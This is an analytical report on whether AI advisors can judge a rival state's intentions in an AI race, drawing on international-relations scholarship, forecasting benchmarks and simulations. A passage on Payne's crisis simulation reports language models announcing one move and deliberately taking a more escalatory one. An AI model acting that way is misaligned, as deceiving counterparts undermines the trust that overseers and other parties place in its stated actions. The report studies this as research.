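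Peaceful statements are particularly hard to back up. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares a state trying to show that its goals are compatible with another's and a state trying to show that it will fight for something. A state that is determined to fight can often prove it with acts that would harm only a weakly committed state. A state that wants to reassure usually has to make itself more vulnerable, which is risky even if its intentions are good. For example, a government that shuts down a tenth of its AI data centres falls behind if its rival doesn't do the same. Many benign governments will therefore hesitate, and their behaviour will look like that of hostile ones.

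It may also be unclear why a state has shown restraint. A government that cancels a large training run could be worried about an accident, short of electricity, or in need of the chips for military work. Yoder argues that a state with incompatible goals will encourage the most flattering interpretation of its cooperative acts.

Intentions can also change much faster than equipment. In April 2025 the American government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured the company it would grant export licences. A Chinese analyst who had correctly read American policy in May would have been out of date by August, although American factories, chips and models were much the same. A new leader, a frightening accident or a single successful experiment could change a government's view of AI just as quickly.

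A rival's intentions often don't belong to any single person. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Jordan Schneider recalls that Congress voted almost unanimously for a law against TikTok, and the president then decided that he wasn't concerned about the issue. Someone in Beijing who asked what the United States intended would have received different answers from Congress and the president. An AI race adds companies, whose executives, investors and safety staff may disagree with each other as well as with their government.

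A rival's equipment is not enough to establish its intentions, because the same data centre can serve benign or hostile plans. Huawei's campus at Horinger could help a hospital read scans, run a chatbot for shoppers or contribute to a reckless attempt to build superhuman AI, and it would look the same in photographs. Governments had a similar problem with conventional weapons. Rosato notes that states at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were offensive and which defensive. The problem is probably worse with chips, because their owner can change what they do by loading different software.

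Finally, even a spy with access to every private conversation couldn't discover some intentions, because leaders haven't formed them yet. They may never have considered what they would do with an AI system far stronger than anyone else's, and having one might change what they want.

### Rosato's case against confidence

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) developed several of these points into a general theory. He argued that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions, by which he means its plans to threaten or use force in the medium to long term. This report uses a broader definition that also covers the risk leaders would accept, but the evidence is similar under both definitions.

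Outsiders can rarely see a state's plans directly, so they have to rely on clues. One possible clue is the state's goal, but Rosato argues that even a state that only wants security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. Goals are also hard to establish. Historians still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination, even with archives and hindsight.

Other clues to a state's intentions come from its ideology and type of government. Rosato argues that states with the same ideology have often fought each other. He gives the First World War as his most striking example, with Germany fighting four other liberal great powers. That example depends on counting the Kaiser's Germany as liberal, which many scholars would not do. He also claims that democracies are no more peaceful than other states, because their leaders know more than the public and can use that to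 get their way.

In his account, behaviour is no better evidence of intentions. Great powers rarely make large arms cuts, since these would leave them exposed and might make them look weak. They join international institutions that cannot punish them. Their past actions are a good guide only if the same leaders have the same goals and face the same circumstances, and circumstances keep changing. Even if a state learned its rival's current intentions, it would not know what the rival would intend in ten years.

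Rosato expanded the argument in his book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), where he calls his position "intentions pessimism". He tested it on relationships that other scholars consider examples of trust:

- Germany and Russia under Bismarck, 1871–90
- Britain and the United States, 1895–1906
- France and Germany, and Japan and the United States, 1919–30
- the Soviet Union and the United States, 1985–90

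He argues that in each case the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other and kept competing for security. The cases are well chosen, because a theory that great powers cannot trust each other should be hardest to defend for the friendliest pairs.

His method has a weakness, though. In the book review *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Irfan (2023) says Rosato attributes Britain's retreat from competition with the United States, and the Soviet Union's at the end of the Cold War, to a lack of resources. Irfan questions whether a state too poor to compete still counts as a great power, in which case the Soviet example is weak evidence about great-power rivalry. Irfan also asks how the intentions of individual leaders add up to the intention of a state. An AI advisor would face the same problem. If four of a rival's seven top officials would keep an agreement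 and three would break it, the advisor would need to know how they make decisions as well as what each of them wants.

### His critics, and what survives

Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to the 2014 article in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), an exchange in *International Security* that also included Rosato. All four had written about how states can learn something about each other's aims.

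Charles Glaser treats military policy as evidence of a state's intentions. A state that builds more weapons than it needs for its own security may convince others that it is greedy, while limits on offensive weapons may reassure them if they can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Andrew Kydd studies *costly signals*, acts that a state with other intentions would be unwilling to take, which a later section examines. Haas and Owen both argue that ideology affects which states see each other as threats. Owen's best-known work explains peace between liberal democracies partly by their ability to recognise one another as liberal.

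Rosato's objections to these ideas are largely those above: states seldom make meaningful cuts, weapons serve several purposes, and states with a common ideology still fight. His later chapter in the 2021 book, *Against Optimism*, considers six arguments for thinking that states can know each other's intentions, including that many weak clues might add up to a reliable one. He rejects all six as logically and empirically flawed, and concludes that it is almost impossible for great powers to trust each other.

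A rival's actions can still give some evidence of its intentions. Suppose a leader thinks a rival is equally likely to be benign or hostile, and the rival then lets foreign inspectors into one of its data centres. If 60% of benign rivals would do this but only 20% of hostile ones, the chance that the rival is benign rises from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The leader still can't be confident, but has learned something that could affect a decision. If 50% of hostile rivals would also let inspectors in, to lull the other side, the chance rises only to about 55%.

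Now suppose the rival does something else equally telling, such as publishing the results of a failed safety test. If the two acts are independent, the odds that the rival is benign become nine to one, a 90% probability. Many weak clues can therefore add up to a strong one. They don't if they have a common cause, as when a rival that wants to look peaceful produces several peaceful-looking acts at once. Rosato's pessimism about combined clues is right for a rival running a campaign of deception, but much less convincing for clues that the rival didn't plan or couldn't easily control.

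The criticism does little to weaken the claims that direct knowledge of intentions is rare and that a reading of today's leaders may not apply to their successors. It refutes the stronger claim that states can learn almost nothing useful, because a leader can act on probabilities. Yoder, who has studied the obstacles to reassurance in detail, says explicitly that they don't make reassurance impossible.

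Rosato's prediction that the United States and China are "destined" for intense competition is weaker still, because leaders can respond to the same uncertainty in different ways. A leader who thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is hostile might race, negotiate or prepare a defence, depending on the downsides of each option. How much confidence a leader needs before holding back depends on what they stand to gain or lose, not on how well anyone can read a rival's intentions.

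### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by Keren Yarhi-Milo, then a political scientist at Princeton, examines what governments use to judge a rival's intentions when the clues are this poor. It covers how the Carter administration judged the Soviet Union in the late 1970s, how the second Reagan administration did so a decade later, and how British governments judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

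Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. Observers might infer intentions from changes in the adversary's military strength, or from other costly acts, such as signing a treaty or invading a neighbour. Or, as she proposed, their jobs and psychology might determine which evidence they notice, so leaders and intelligence agencies would reach their judgments in different ways.

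To separate these explanations, she checked whether opinions changed when each one predicted they would, and whether the people involved mentioned the relevant evidence. With an arms treaty, for example, opinions should change when the weapons disappear if military strength is what matters, or on the day of the signature if the act of signing matters.

Her own explanation fitted the cases best. Intelligence organisations inferred intentions mainly from weapons inventories, while leaders gave great weight to personal impressions and their own theories about how the adversary behaved. Agencies rely on inventories because they can track armed forces, which stay in known bases and have to train, and because an agency that has spent years counting missiles tends to use the count to answer other questions too. Agencies could also count AI data centres, which have cooling units and power lines,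 and use that count in the same way.

At the end of the Cold War, American leaders and intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions very differently. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made a series of major concessions, but the agencies described his arms control proposals as tactics to weaken the West's support for new weapons. Ronald Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, based their conclusions largely on meeting Gorbachev, and by mid-1988 they had fundamentally changed their minds. The agencies did not revise their estimates of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. In an estimate issued five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

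Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, also trusted his impressions. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler was "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of his ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. By mid-1934, Robert Vansittart, a senior Foreign Office official, had concluded, partly from Hitler's writings and speeches, that Hitler was determined to overturn the existing order in eastern Europe. Chamberlain changed his mind only when Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939, breaking assurances Hitler had given him personally.

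Choosing a test of intentions in advance didn't necessarily help. Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote in 1937 that he would doubt that Germany had aggressive intentions towards Britain until it went back on the 1935 naval agreement. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, but this was a month after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, too late for Henderson's test to be useful.

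Yarhi-Milo did not test who was right. She explains that she would first have had to establish what the German and Soviet leaders really believed their own intentions to be. Impressions may have misled Chamberlain and served Reagan well, but two cases can't show which method is better in general. Her evidence on the agencies also fits the simpler idea that military strength drives judgments of intent, as she acknowledges in the Reagan case. All her observers were Western democracies judging dictatorships, because the archives of other governments are too thin to support the comparison.

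Even so, the study adds to the argument about AI advisors. In her cases, the agencies lacked good information about intentions, so they judged motives from weapons counts, which was worse than leaving the question open. If AI analysts did the same, they could take a report of 200,000 new chips and tell a leader that the rival was preparing to race.

Better evidence may not persuade the people who most need it. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals mainly changed the minds of people who needed reassurance least, and so widened disagreement. The experiments did not test heads of government, but Yarhi-Milo similarly reasoned that hawkish leaders would tend to explain away an adversary's concessions.

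### Power that nobody has yet

All this concerns rivals whose strength changes gradually, but a race to build advanced AI could suddenly make one side far stronger than the rest. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper focuses on a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get one's way across all forms of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that AI could provide one, since the holder would also have to make nuclear retaliation harmless enough to ignore. But foreign governments might fear it anyway, and might even start a war to prevent it.

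Patell and Guest identify two reasons why evidence of good intentions today may not reassure anyone about the future. The first, the *power shift problem*, is that a state's circumstances can change. It may behave well now because misbehaving would do it serious harm, but that harm may become trivial once it has overwhelming power. Suppose a state would lose 10 units in trade and reputation by breaking a promise. If it would gain only 3, it will keep its word whatever its character. If powerful AI raised the gain to 100, the same loss would no longer stop it. Observers who had seen it keep a hundred promises at the lower stakes would have learned little about what it would do at the higher ones.

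An aggressive state can exploit this by behaving well until it has the advantage. Yoder finds the same difficulty with rising powers in general. The weaker they are, the more they have to cooperate, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what they will do when they are strong.

The *type shift problem* is that a state's character can change. Standard models of signalling give each state a fixed "type", such as benign or aggressive, which it knows and others have to infer. But governments change, and people change their minds. Suppose a foreign analyst is 90% sure that America's present leaders would never trample anyone, and thinks that each of the next two changes of government has a 20% chance of bringing in leaders who would. If we ignore the possibility of a change back, the analyst's confidence after both changes falls to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%. Power itself may also change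 people, and no government has ever had the kind of power in question, so there is no record of its effects.

The two problems call for different remedies. A much larger penalty for breaking a promise would help with a power shift, if anyone could find one large enough, but it would also have to bind leaders who never made the promise. Better intelligence on present leaders would help with neither problem unless those leaders had already decided how they would use overwhelming power and were still in office when they got it.

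Estimates of capability and intentions both go out of date. An analyst can adjust last year's capability figure for the rate at which computing power has been growing, but nobody has a comparable rate for changes in how trustworthy a government is.

Patell and Guest allow that reassurance might work. A rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America is on course to get one, or that America would want to use one against the rival. If the rival gives these three claims probabilities of 30%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, the combined chance is 6%. Lowering only the last probability to 20% would halve the combined chance to 3%, which might be enough to make a preventive war look foolish. The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case America's restraint would only need to last until then.

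### Whether China's leadership wants human-level AI

Americans who argue for racing often assume that China's leaders are trying to build AGI, or human-level AI. If they are, a unilateral American pause could give China the lead. But if they mainly want to use AI in factories, hospitals and offices, China may not be competing in much of the supposed race.

Some Chinese developers want to build artificial general intelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said in interviews that this is his company's goal. Huawei's growing output and campuses like Horinger would help with such a project. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study which found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American state power after its AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players. This shows that the researchers worried about American AI, but not that their leaders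 had decided to match it.

China's official plans point more towards wide use of AI. The "AI Plus" plan that the State Council published in August 2025 sets its main numerical targets for adoption, including a rate above 70% for smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Schneider paraphrases Xi Jinping, China's leader, as saying that China should become more self-reliant while the rest of the world becomes more dependent on it. Cheap, good and widely used AI would serve that goal without a breakthrough to human-level systems.

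Helen Toner, the interim director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research institute, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the two countries aren't discussing how to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) because they don't agree on what the problem is. At one discussion she attended, the Chinese organisers were divided over whether to concentrate on superintelligence or to include broader questions of development. This fits the view that China has no settled aim, but it is weak evidence of what the Politburo thinks, since Toner was describing the organisers of a single meeting.

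After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the American account, both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement a day later referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", the *Express Tribune* reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Beijing's wording could mean that China's leaders now take superintelligence seriously, or that they were being polite about an American phrase.

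China's shortage of chips makes its intentions harder to read. The country's small share of the world's AI computing power could reflect a government that doesn't want to spend more on frontier AI, or one that wants to but can't buy the hardware. By restricting what a rival can do, export controls also hide what it would choose to do. If Washington lifted the controls, Chinese purchases would reveal a good deal about Chinese aims, but few American leaders would give up the controls to get that information.

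There is good evidence that some Chinese companies want to build human-level AI, but only weak evidence that the leadership has either made it a national priority or rejected the idea. The leadership could change its mind quickly, particularly if an American company announced a breakthrough, and the chips it would need are the same ones now used for other purposes.

### Whether safety pledges predict conduct

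Companies are easier to read than governments in one respect, because several have published what they would do in dangerous situations. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for stronger models, and the company promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

The company's page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026) describes version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite built around "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" and "Risk Reports". *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), by the news site Semafor, and *The end of voluntary pauses*, published the same month by the newsletter Transformer, reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards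 were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A rival that relied on the old text in January would have been wrong by March, even if nobody had lied. The people who wrote the promise may have meant it and then concluded, as the competition grew, that pausing alone would achieve little. From outside, a sincere promise that a company later abandons looks much like one it never intended to keep. The company had also written the policy itself, so it could change it more easily than a firm bound by law or contract could have changed its commitments.

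Still, a published pledge has some value as evidence. Staff, journalists and customers can hold a company to it, and the company has to make any changes in public. Rivals could see when Anthropic's commitment changed and in which direction, whereas they could not have seen a private change in its intentions. Dropping the promise removes one reason to expect the company to pause, but doesn't prove that it never will.

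Under the old policy, someone trying to predict a pause had to judge Anthropic's safeguards and whether it would keep its word. Under the new condition, they must also work out how far ahead the company believes it is. If Anthropic judged its lead by benchmark scores, an error of a few months in its estimate could decide whether the commitment applied.

A benign rival might well set such a condition, but a company that never wanted to pause could adopt the same wording, confident that some competitor would always be close enough to excuse it from pausing. Readers can't tell from the text alone which kind of company wrote it, and a close race would give both kinds the same reason to continue.

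## What an AI analyst would know and report

A human analyst might need a week to compare Anthropic's new policy with everything the company had previously said about pausing. An AI system could do it in minutes, then do the same for every laboratory and ministry in a rival country. If reading on that scale revealed what people plan to do, premise 1 would be false, because advisors would know a rival's intentions nearly as well as they know its chips.

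### Forecasting political decisions

The most encouraging evidence comes from forecasting contests. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, the forecasting site Metaculus's seasonal tournament, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Entrants gave probabilities for questions such as whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and those whose forecasts were most accurate for longest scored the most points.

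Restricting data centres is a political decision, so AI systems can evidently predict some of what politicians will do. They have also improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that professional forecasters outscored AI systems in each of four quarterly comparisons, the last in the second quarter of 2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still projected that AI would not overtake those professionals until mid-2027. The Cup doesn't show that AI has already overtaken them, since its entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

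ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would do at least that badly 41% of the time by chance. But the superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects to this fixed baseline. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, adds that entrants receive the current price on questions drawn from prediction markets, and that none of the 527 forecasters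 on the benchmark had clearly beaten that price by August. An advisor studying a rival's secret plans would have no such price to start from.

A leader most wants to know whether a rival will pause if their own country does, and that kind of question is harder to answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Even a correct answer could mislead. Suppose there is a 60% chance that China will pause if America does. Much of that 60% may come from futures in which a frightening accident makes both countries stop, and without an accident an American pause might not lead China to pause. The leader needs to know what the pause itself would cause. The institute is studying such causal forecasts with a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*,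 because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows, which they can't do with real governments.

The Cup also covers about four months, while an agreement to slow down would have to last for years. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI systems' calibration would carry over to vaguer questions about the distant future. That problem affects capabilities too. According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. The advantage in premise 1 is therefore clearer for what a rival has now than for what it will be able to build in three years.

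### Simulated leaders and lie detection

The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) describes a tool that lets CIA analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The tool supports the agency's older practice of building profiles of leaders from spies' reports and public information. The agency's technology chief praised how quickly and cheaply his staff got it working, but the article gives no figures on how often the virtual leaders answer as the real ones would.

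A simulation of a rival leader could help an analyst rehearse a negotiation, but its evidence about the leader's intentions is only as good as its sources. If a president has promised in every speech to honour a pause, but has told only her security adviser that she won't, a simulation based on the speeches will show her honouring it.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) also had models decide for whole governments. It gave them briefing papers, country profiles and a list of past incidents, then had them choose an economic, a security and a diplomatic action for each of five governments in every round. The models could choose only from a fixed list of actions. Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that multiple-choice tests can be useful for narrow tasks but mislead when people treat them as a measure of diplomatic judgment. One reason is that a real government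 can take actions the test doesn't offer.

A more direct approach is to ask whether a leader is lying. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies in text by computer. Across 3,653 models, the average accuracy was 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Large language models did no better than older methods, and careful manual methods reach about 70%.

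An accuracy of 74% would be valuable if it applied to diplomacy. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival is hostile, and the rival promises to keep an agreement. If a detector that is right 74% of the time about both truths and lies labels the promise a lie, the chance that the rival is hostile rises to about 65%.

The detector probably wouldn't be very good. About 42% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed concerned fake reviews, and only about 12% used statements that researchers could verify as true or false. Accuracy also fell when researchers tested a model on a dataset they hadn't trained it on. A government's promise differs from a fake hotel review even more than those datasets differ from each other, because several officials may have drafted the promise and the person who reads it out may believe it.

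Language models can also lean towards believing people. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) calls this *truth bias*, the probability of judging a message true whether or not it is, and notes that few studies have tested AI at detecting deception. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found the bias in language models given a simple instruction, and larger models were not notably more accurate. Those models are now old, but the same bias would limit any detector. If a detector accepts 90% of true promises and 70% of false ones, its acceptance of a rival's promise lowers the chance of hostility only from 40% to 34%.

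### Judging an opponent in a simulated crisis

A simulation can supply a record of what each side privately chose, which diplomacy rarely does. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent's credibility, forecast the opponent's next move, announced its own move and then privately chose one, which could differ from the announcement.

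The models' descriptions of one another were fairly accurate. They described Gemini as erratic, for instance, and its actions matched its announcements only half the time. Their forecasts were also reasonable in games without a deadline. Payne scored actions from −95, for complete surrender, to 1,000, for all-out nuclear war. In those games, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

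The models were worse at noticing when an opponent that had seemed honest stopped being honest. Claude did what it announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. In the middle of the scale, around the first use of nuclear weapons, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adapt to it. They rated Claude's recent announcements "highly credible" 51% of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-5.2's.

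Deadlines caused the worst errors. In one game GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened, so Gemini predicted a conventional attack on what turned out to be the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead ordered a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident rule in the simulation turned into all-out war. Gemini had read the pattern correctly, but it came from turns when less was at stake. An advisor that relied on a rival's record of keeping small promises could make the same mistake, as Patell and Guest's power shift problem implies.

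The accident rule sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model, so the opponent saw the move but could not tell whether it was deliberate. In an AI race, a dangerous release or a cyberattack by a badly supervised system could leave a foreign analyst equally unsure.

These results may not apply to an advisor, which might judge more coolly than a model playing to win. Each deadline also came with its own scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Newer models may do better. But the players saw their opponent's true choice after every turn, an advantage no real advisor will have.

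### Too few known answers

Forecasting systems have become good partly because many of their forecasts can be checked against outcomes. ForecastBench provisionally ranks a new system once at least 225 of its questions have resolved, usually about ten days after the system enters. If an advisor is right 80% of the time, testing it on 225 questions would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points.

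For intentions, an examiner might find 20 historical cases in which archives later showed what a leader had planned. With so few cases, the standard error on an advisor's measured accuracy would be about 9 percentage points. An advisor that claimed 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would get 16 cases right on average, while one that claimed the same confidence but was right only 65% of the time would get 13. Chance could easily hide that difference. There may not even be 20 usable cases, since historians still argue about what Imperial Germany wanted.

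The old cases are also flawed as test questions because their outcomes are in the models' training data. Any language model has been trained on text describing how Hitler broke his word after Munich. Telling a model to ignore the outcome doesn't work well. One study in the Metaculus synthesis measured a 52% gap in forecasting scores when models were told to answer as if they had no information about an outcome. Companies can remove the answers for recent events by training or testing on snapshots of older data, but a snapshot for a 1938 case would have to exclude almost everything that modern models are trained on.

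Secrecy and misrepresentation cause much of this shortage. Pozniak and Sania add that nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. They screened nearly 80,000 papers, mostly by title and abstract, for work that evaluated AI on foreign policy and found 12.

Machine reading will also change what governments write. A government that expects a rival's AI system to read its speeches, planning documents and research papers can write them with that system in mind. It could run a speech through several commercial models, see which phrases they flagged as suspicious and revise until they rated the speech as reassuring. A benign government might do this to avoid being misunderstood, but a hostile government could use the same method to mislead its rival. The tests would better predict how the rival's system would interpret the speech if both sides bought their models from the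 same few companies.

Hickey (2024) writes in *The GPT Dilemma* that AI makes misleading information easier to produce, but can also help distinguish civilian from military activity by searching for patterns across many fields. This search matters most for clues that nobody thought to manage, such as a provincial tender for equipment or a job advertisement that contradicts a ministry's stated policy. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) mentions a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for a forecasting contest, which a human team would rarely have time to do.

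AI will probably improve knowledge of both a rival's capabilities and its intentions. It already helps forecast what a rival will do in the next few months, and some of those forecasts depend on what its leaders want. There is no comparable evidence that AI can tell whether those leaders would keep a promise when breaking it would win the race, so premise 1 still holds for that kind of intention.

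### Whether an honest advisor would mostly report capabilities

Under premise 2, an honest advisor mostly reports what it can establish. Suppose a leader asks for a briefing, and the advisor has a sourced estimate of the rival's computing power and a vague impression of its plans. The advisor can defend the estimate line by line, but if it leads with the impression and the leader asks how it knows, it has no good answer. A careful advisor might therefore put the estimate on the first page and the impression in a footnote.

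The leader's questions also steer the analyst toward capabilities, because "How many chips do they have?" can be answered with a number, while "What do they want?" takes an essay. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* quotes military scholars who say that President Kennedy's central question in the Cuban missile crisis was how far the Soviet Union would go, not whether there were missiles on the island. The essay also cites Elting Morison, a historian of technology, who worried in 1966 that computers might encourage people who think they can learn everything important by breaking experience into measurable parts.

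Regular reporting would strengthen the bias. A rival's chip count changes every month, while the estimate of its intentions might stay at 40% for a year. If monthly briefings include only what has changed, the leader will read twelve accurate updates on chips and none on intentions.

Companies that sell AI advisors have a similar incentive, because they want a record of accurate answers, and answers about capabilities can be checked sooner than answers about intentions. An advisor tuned to do well on questions about capabilities might handle questions about intentions badly, or avoid them.

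Honesty doesn't require any of this, though. An honest advisor can say, "I think there is a 40% chance that they would break an agreement, and I could easily be wrong by 20 points." Leaders may find such answers less strange than they once did. Forecasting companies already sell probability estimates to businesses, and The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one of them, Mantic, has worked for the British government.

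Honesty might even require an advisor to say how little a rival's capabilities prove about its intentions. If the advisor reports 200,000 new chips and can foresee that the leader will take them as proof of hostility, stopping there leaves a false impression. Whether premise 2 holds thus depends partly on what "reports truthfully" means. If it means only that each statement is true, the premise is plausible. If it also means not leaving impressions that the advisor knows to be false, a good advisor would say something about intentions in every briefing that touched on them.

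The claim that a rival's capabilities are easier to measure than its intentions is easier to defend as a claim about precision. Even an ideal briefing would include a fairly narrow range for computing power and a wide one for intentions. Whether the wide range could change a decision depends on what the leader stands to lose. But an advisor that knows little about a rival's intentions can still keep a leader from believing something false about them.

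### What a new data centre proves

Suppose an advisor thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival is hostile and a 60% chance that it is benign. Satellite photographs then show a large new data centre. The advisor judges that 90% of hostile rivals and 80% of benign ones would have built it.

Imagine 100 such rivals. Of the 40 hostile ones, 36 would have built the data centre, and so would 48 of the 60 benign ones. The hostile share of the builders is

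36 ÷ (36 + 48) = 0.43

The discovery has raised the chance of hostility by three percentage points, from 0.40 to 0.43.

Another analyst starts from the same 0.40 and agrees about hostile rivals, but thinks that only 30% of benign ones would have built the data centre. That leaves 18 benign builders, so the chance of hostility becomes 36 ÷ (36 + 18), or 0.67. This analyst would tell the leader that the photographs had changed the rival from probably benign to probably hostile. The two analysts have the same photographs and might agree exactly on the number of chips inside. They differ only about how likely a benign rival is to build the data centre, which satellite photographs can't show.

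The 80% figure is a much better guess. The same computing power has civilian and military uses, as Hickey points out, and nearly any large country would want it for ordinary economic reasons. A benign rival that expects a race has another reason to build it.

The analyst who said 30% may have pictured a benign rival that has already decided to slow down. People and models can also assume that others think as they do. In Payne's simulation, Claude often went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, but Claude was doing it deliberately. An analyst whose own country would build such a data centre only if it had hostile plans could make a similar mistake about a rival.

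A model can also err in the opposite direction. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models playing out a crisis between the United States and China did not meaningfully account for differences between opponents. An advisor like this would think hostile and benign rivals nearly equally likely to take any given action. It would rightly infer little about a rival's intentions from the data centre, but it would also infer little from the rival opening its laboratories to inspectors.

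The error from the 30% estimate grows as similar evidence accumulates. Suppose the rival builds three data centres and each analyst treats them as independent evidence. The analyst who said 80% reaches a probability of 0.49, and the one who said 30% reaches 0.95. Even 0.49 is probably too high, because a single five-year plan may have produced all three buildings, in which case the second and third add almost no evidence.

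The leader would learn more if the rival had not built a data centre. By the first analyst's figures, of every 100 possible rivals, 4 would be hostile and not have built one, and 12 would be benign and not have built one, so the chance of hostility would fall to 0.25. But this assumes the rival could have built one, and a shortage of chips may have prevented it.

The 80% is a guess. If the true share of benign rivals that would build is anywhere from 60% to 95%, the chance of hostility after the discovery ranges from 0.50 down to 0.39. An honest advisor would give that range and explain that it comes from doubt about how benign rivals behave, which a better photograph would not reduce.

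### Reporting practices that would prevent the error

The simplest safeguard is to make the advisor write down what share of hostile rivals would do this, and what share of benign ones, before it gives a conclusion. A colleague could then challenge the 30%. It would be better still to record the rates before the discovery, because an advisor that has just seen a vast new campus may choose rates that make the campus seem important. A separate system, or a person who doesn't know what the satellite found, could set them instead.

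An AI analyst should also report each capability finding beside the current estimate of intentions, even when that estimate hasn't changed. In Yarhi-Milo's cases, agencies that lacked better evidence inferred motives from weapons counts, and explicitly reporting "no change" makes that harder to do by accident. The analyst should count buildings that come from one plan as one piece of evidence.

Some habits from forecasting contests would help. A Metaculus survey of people who built AI forecasters found that 40% of the top 15 prize winners calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of winners in the bottom half. Many successful builders also capped their probabilities, so that one misreading couldn't produce near-certainty. An advisor might cap the chance of hostility at, say, 0.60 when the only evidence is about capabilities. The analyst who reached 0.95 would have hit that limit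 after the first data centre and had to explain why.

Contestants also correct their systems' probabilities against past results. If events that a system called 90% likely happened only 75% of the time, they lower its later forecasts. Advisors can't do this directly for intentions, because so few cases resolve, but they can make smaller predictions that do. For example, an advisor could say that a benign rival has a 60% chance of publishing its safety test results by June, and a hostile one 20%. After a few dozen such predictions have resolved, the leader will know how far to trust the advisor on the acts that distinguish benign rivals from hostile ones, at least when the stakes are low.

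Pozniak and Sania recommend breaking foreign policy work into limited tasks that can be tested separately and then combined. They also recommend checking the steps of the reasoning, since the outcome may take years to appear, and want tests to reward systems that preserve uncertainty. For the data centre, that would mean giving full marks to an entry like this: "The new site probably has a capacity of 80,000 to 110,000 H100e. Most rivals would build it whether or not they would keep an agreement, so the chance that this one would race regardless rises only from 40% to 43%, with a plausible range of 39% to 50%."

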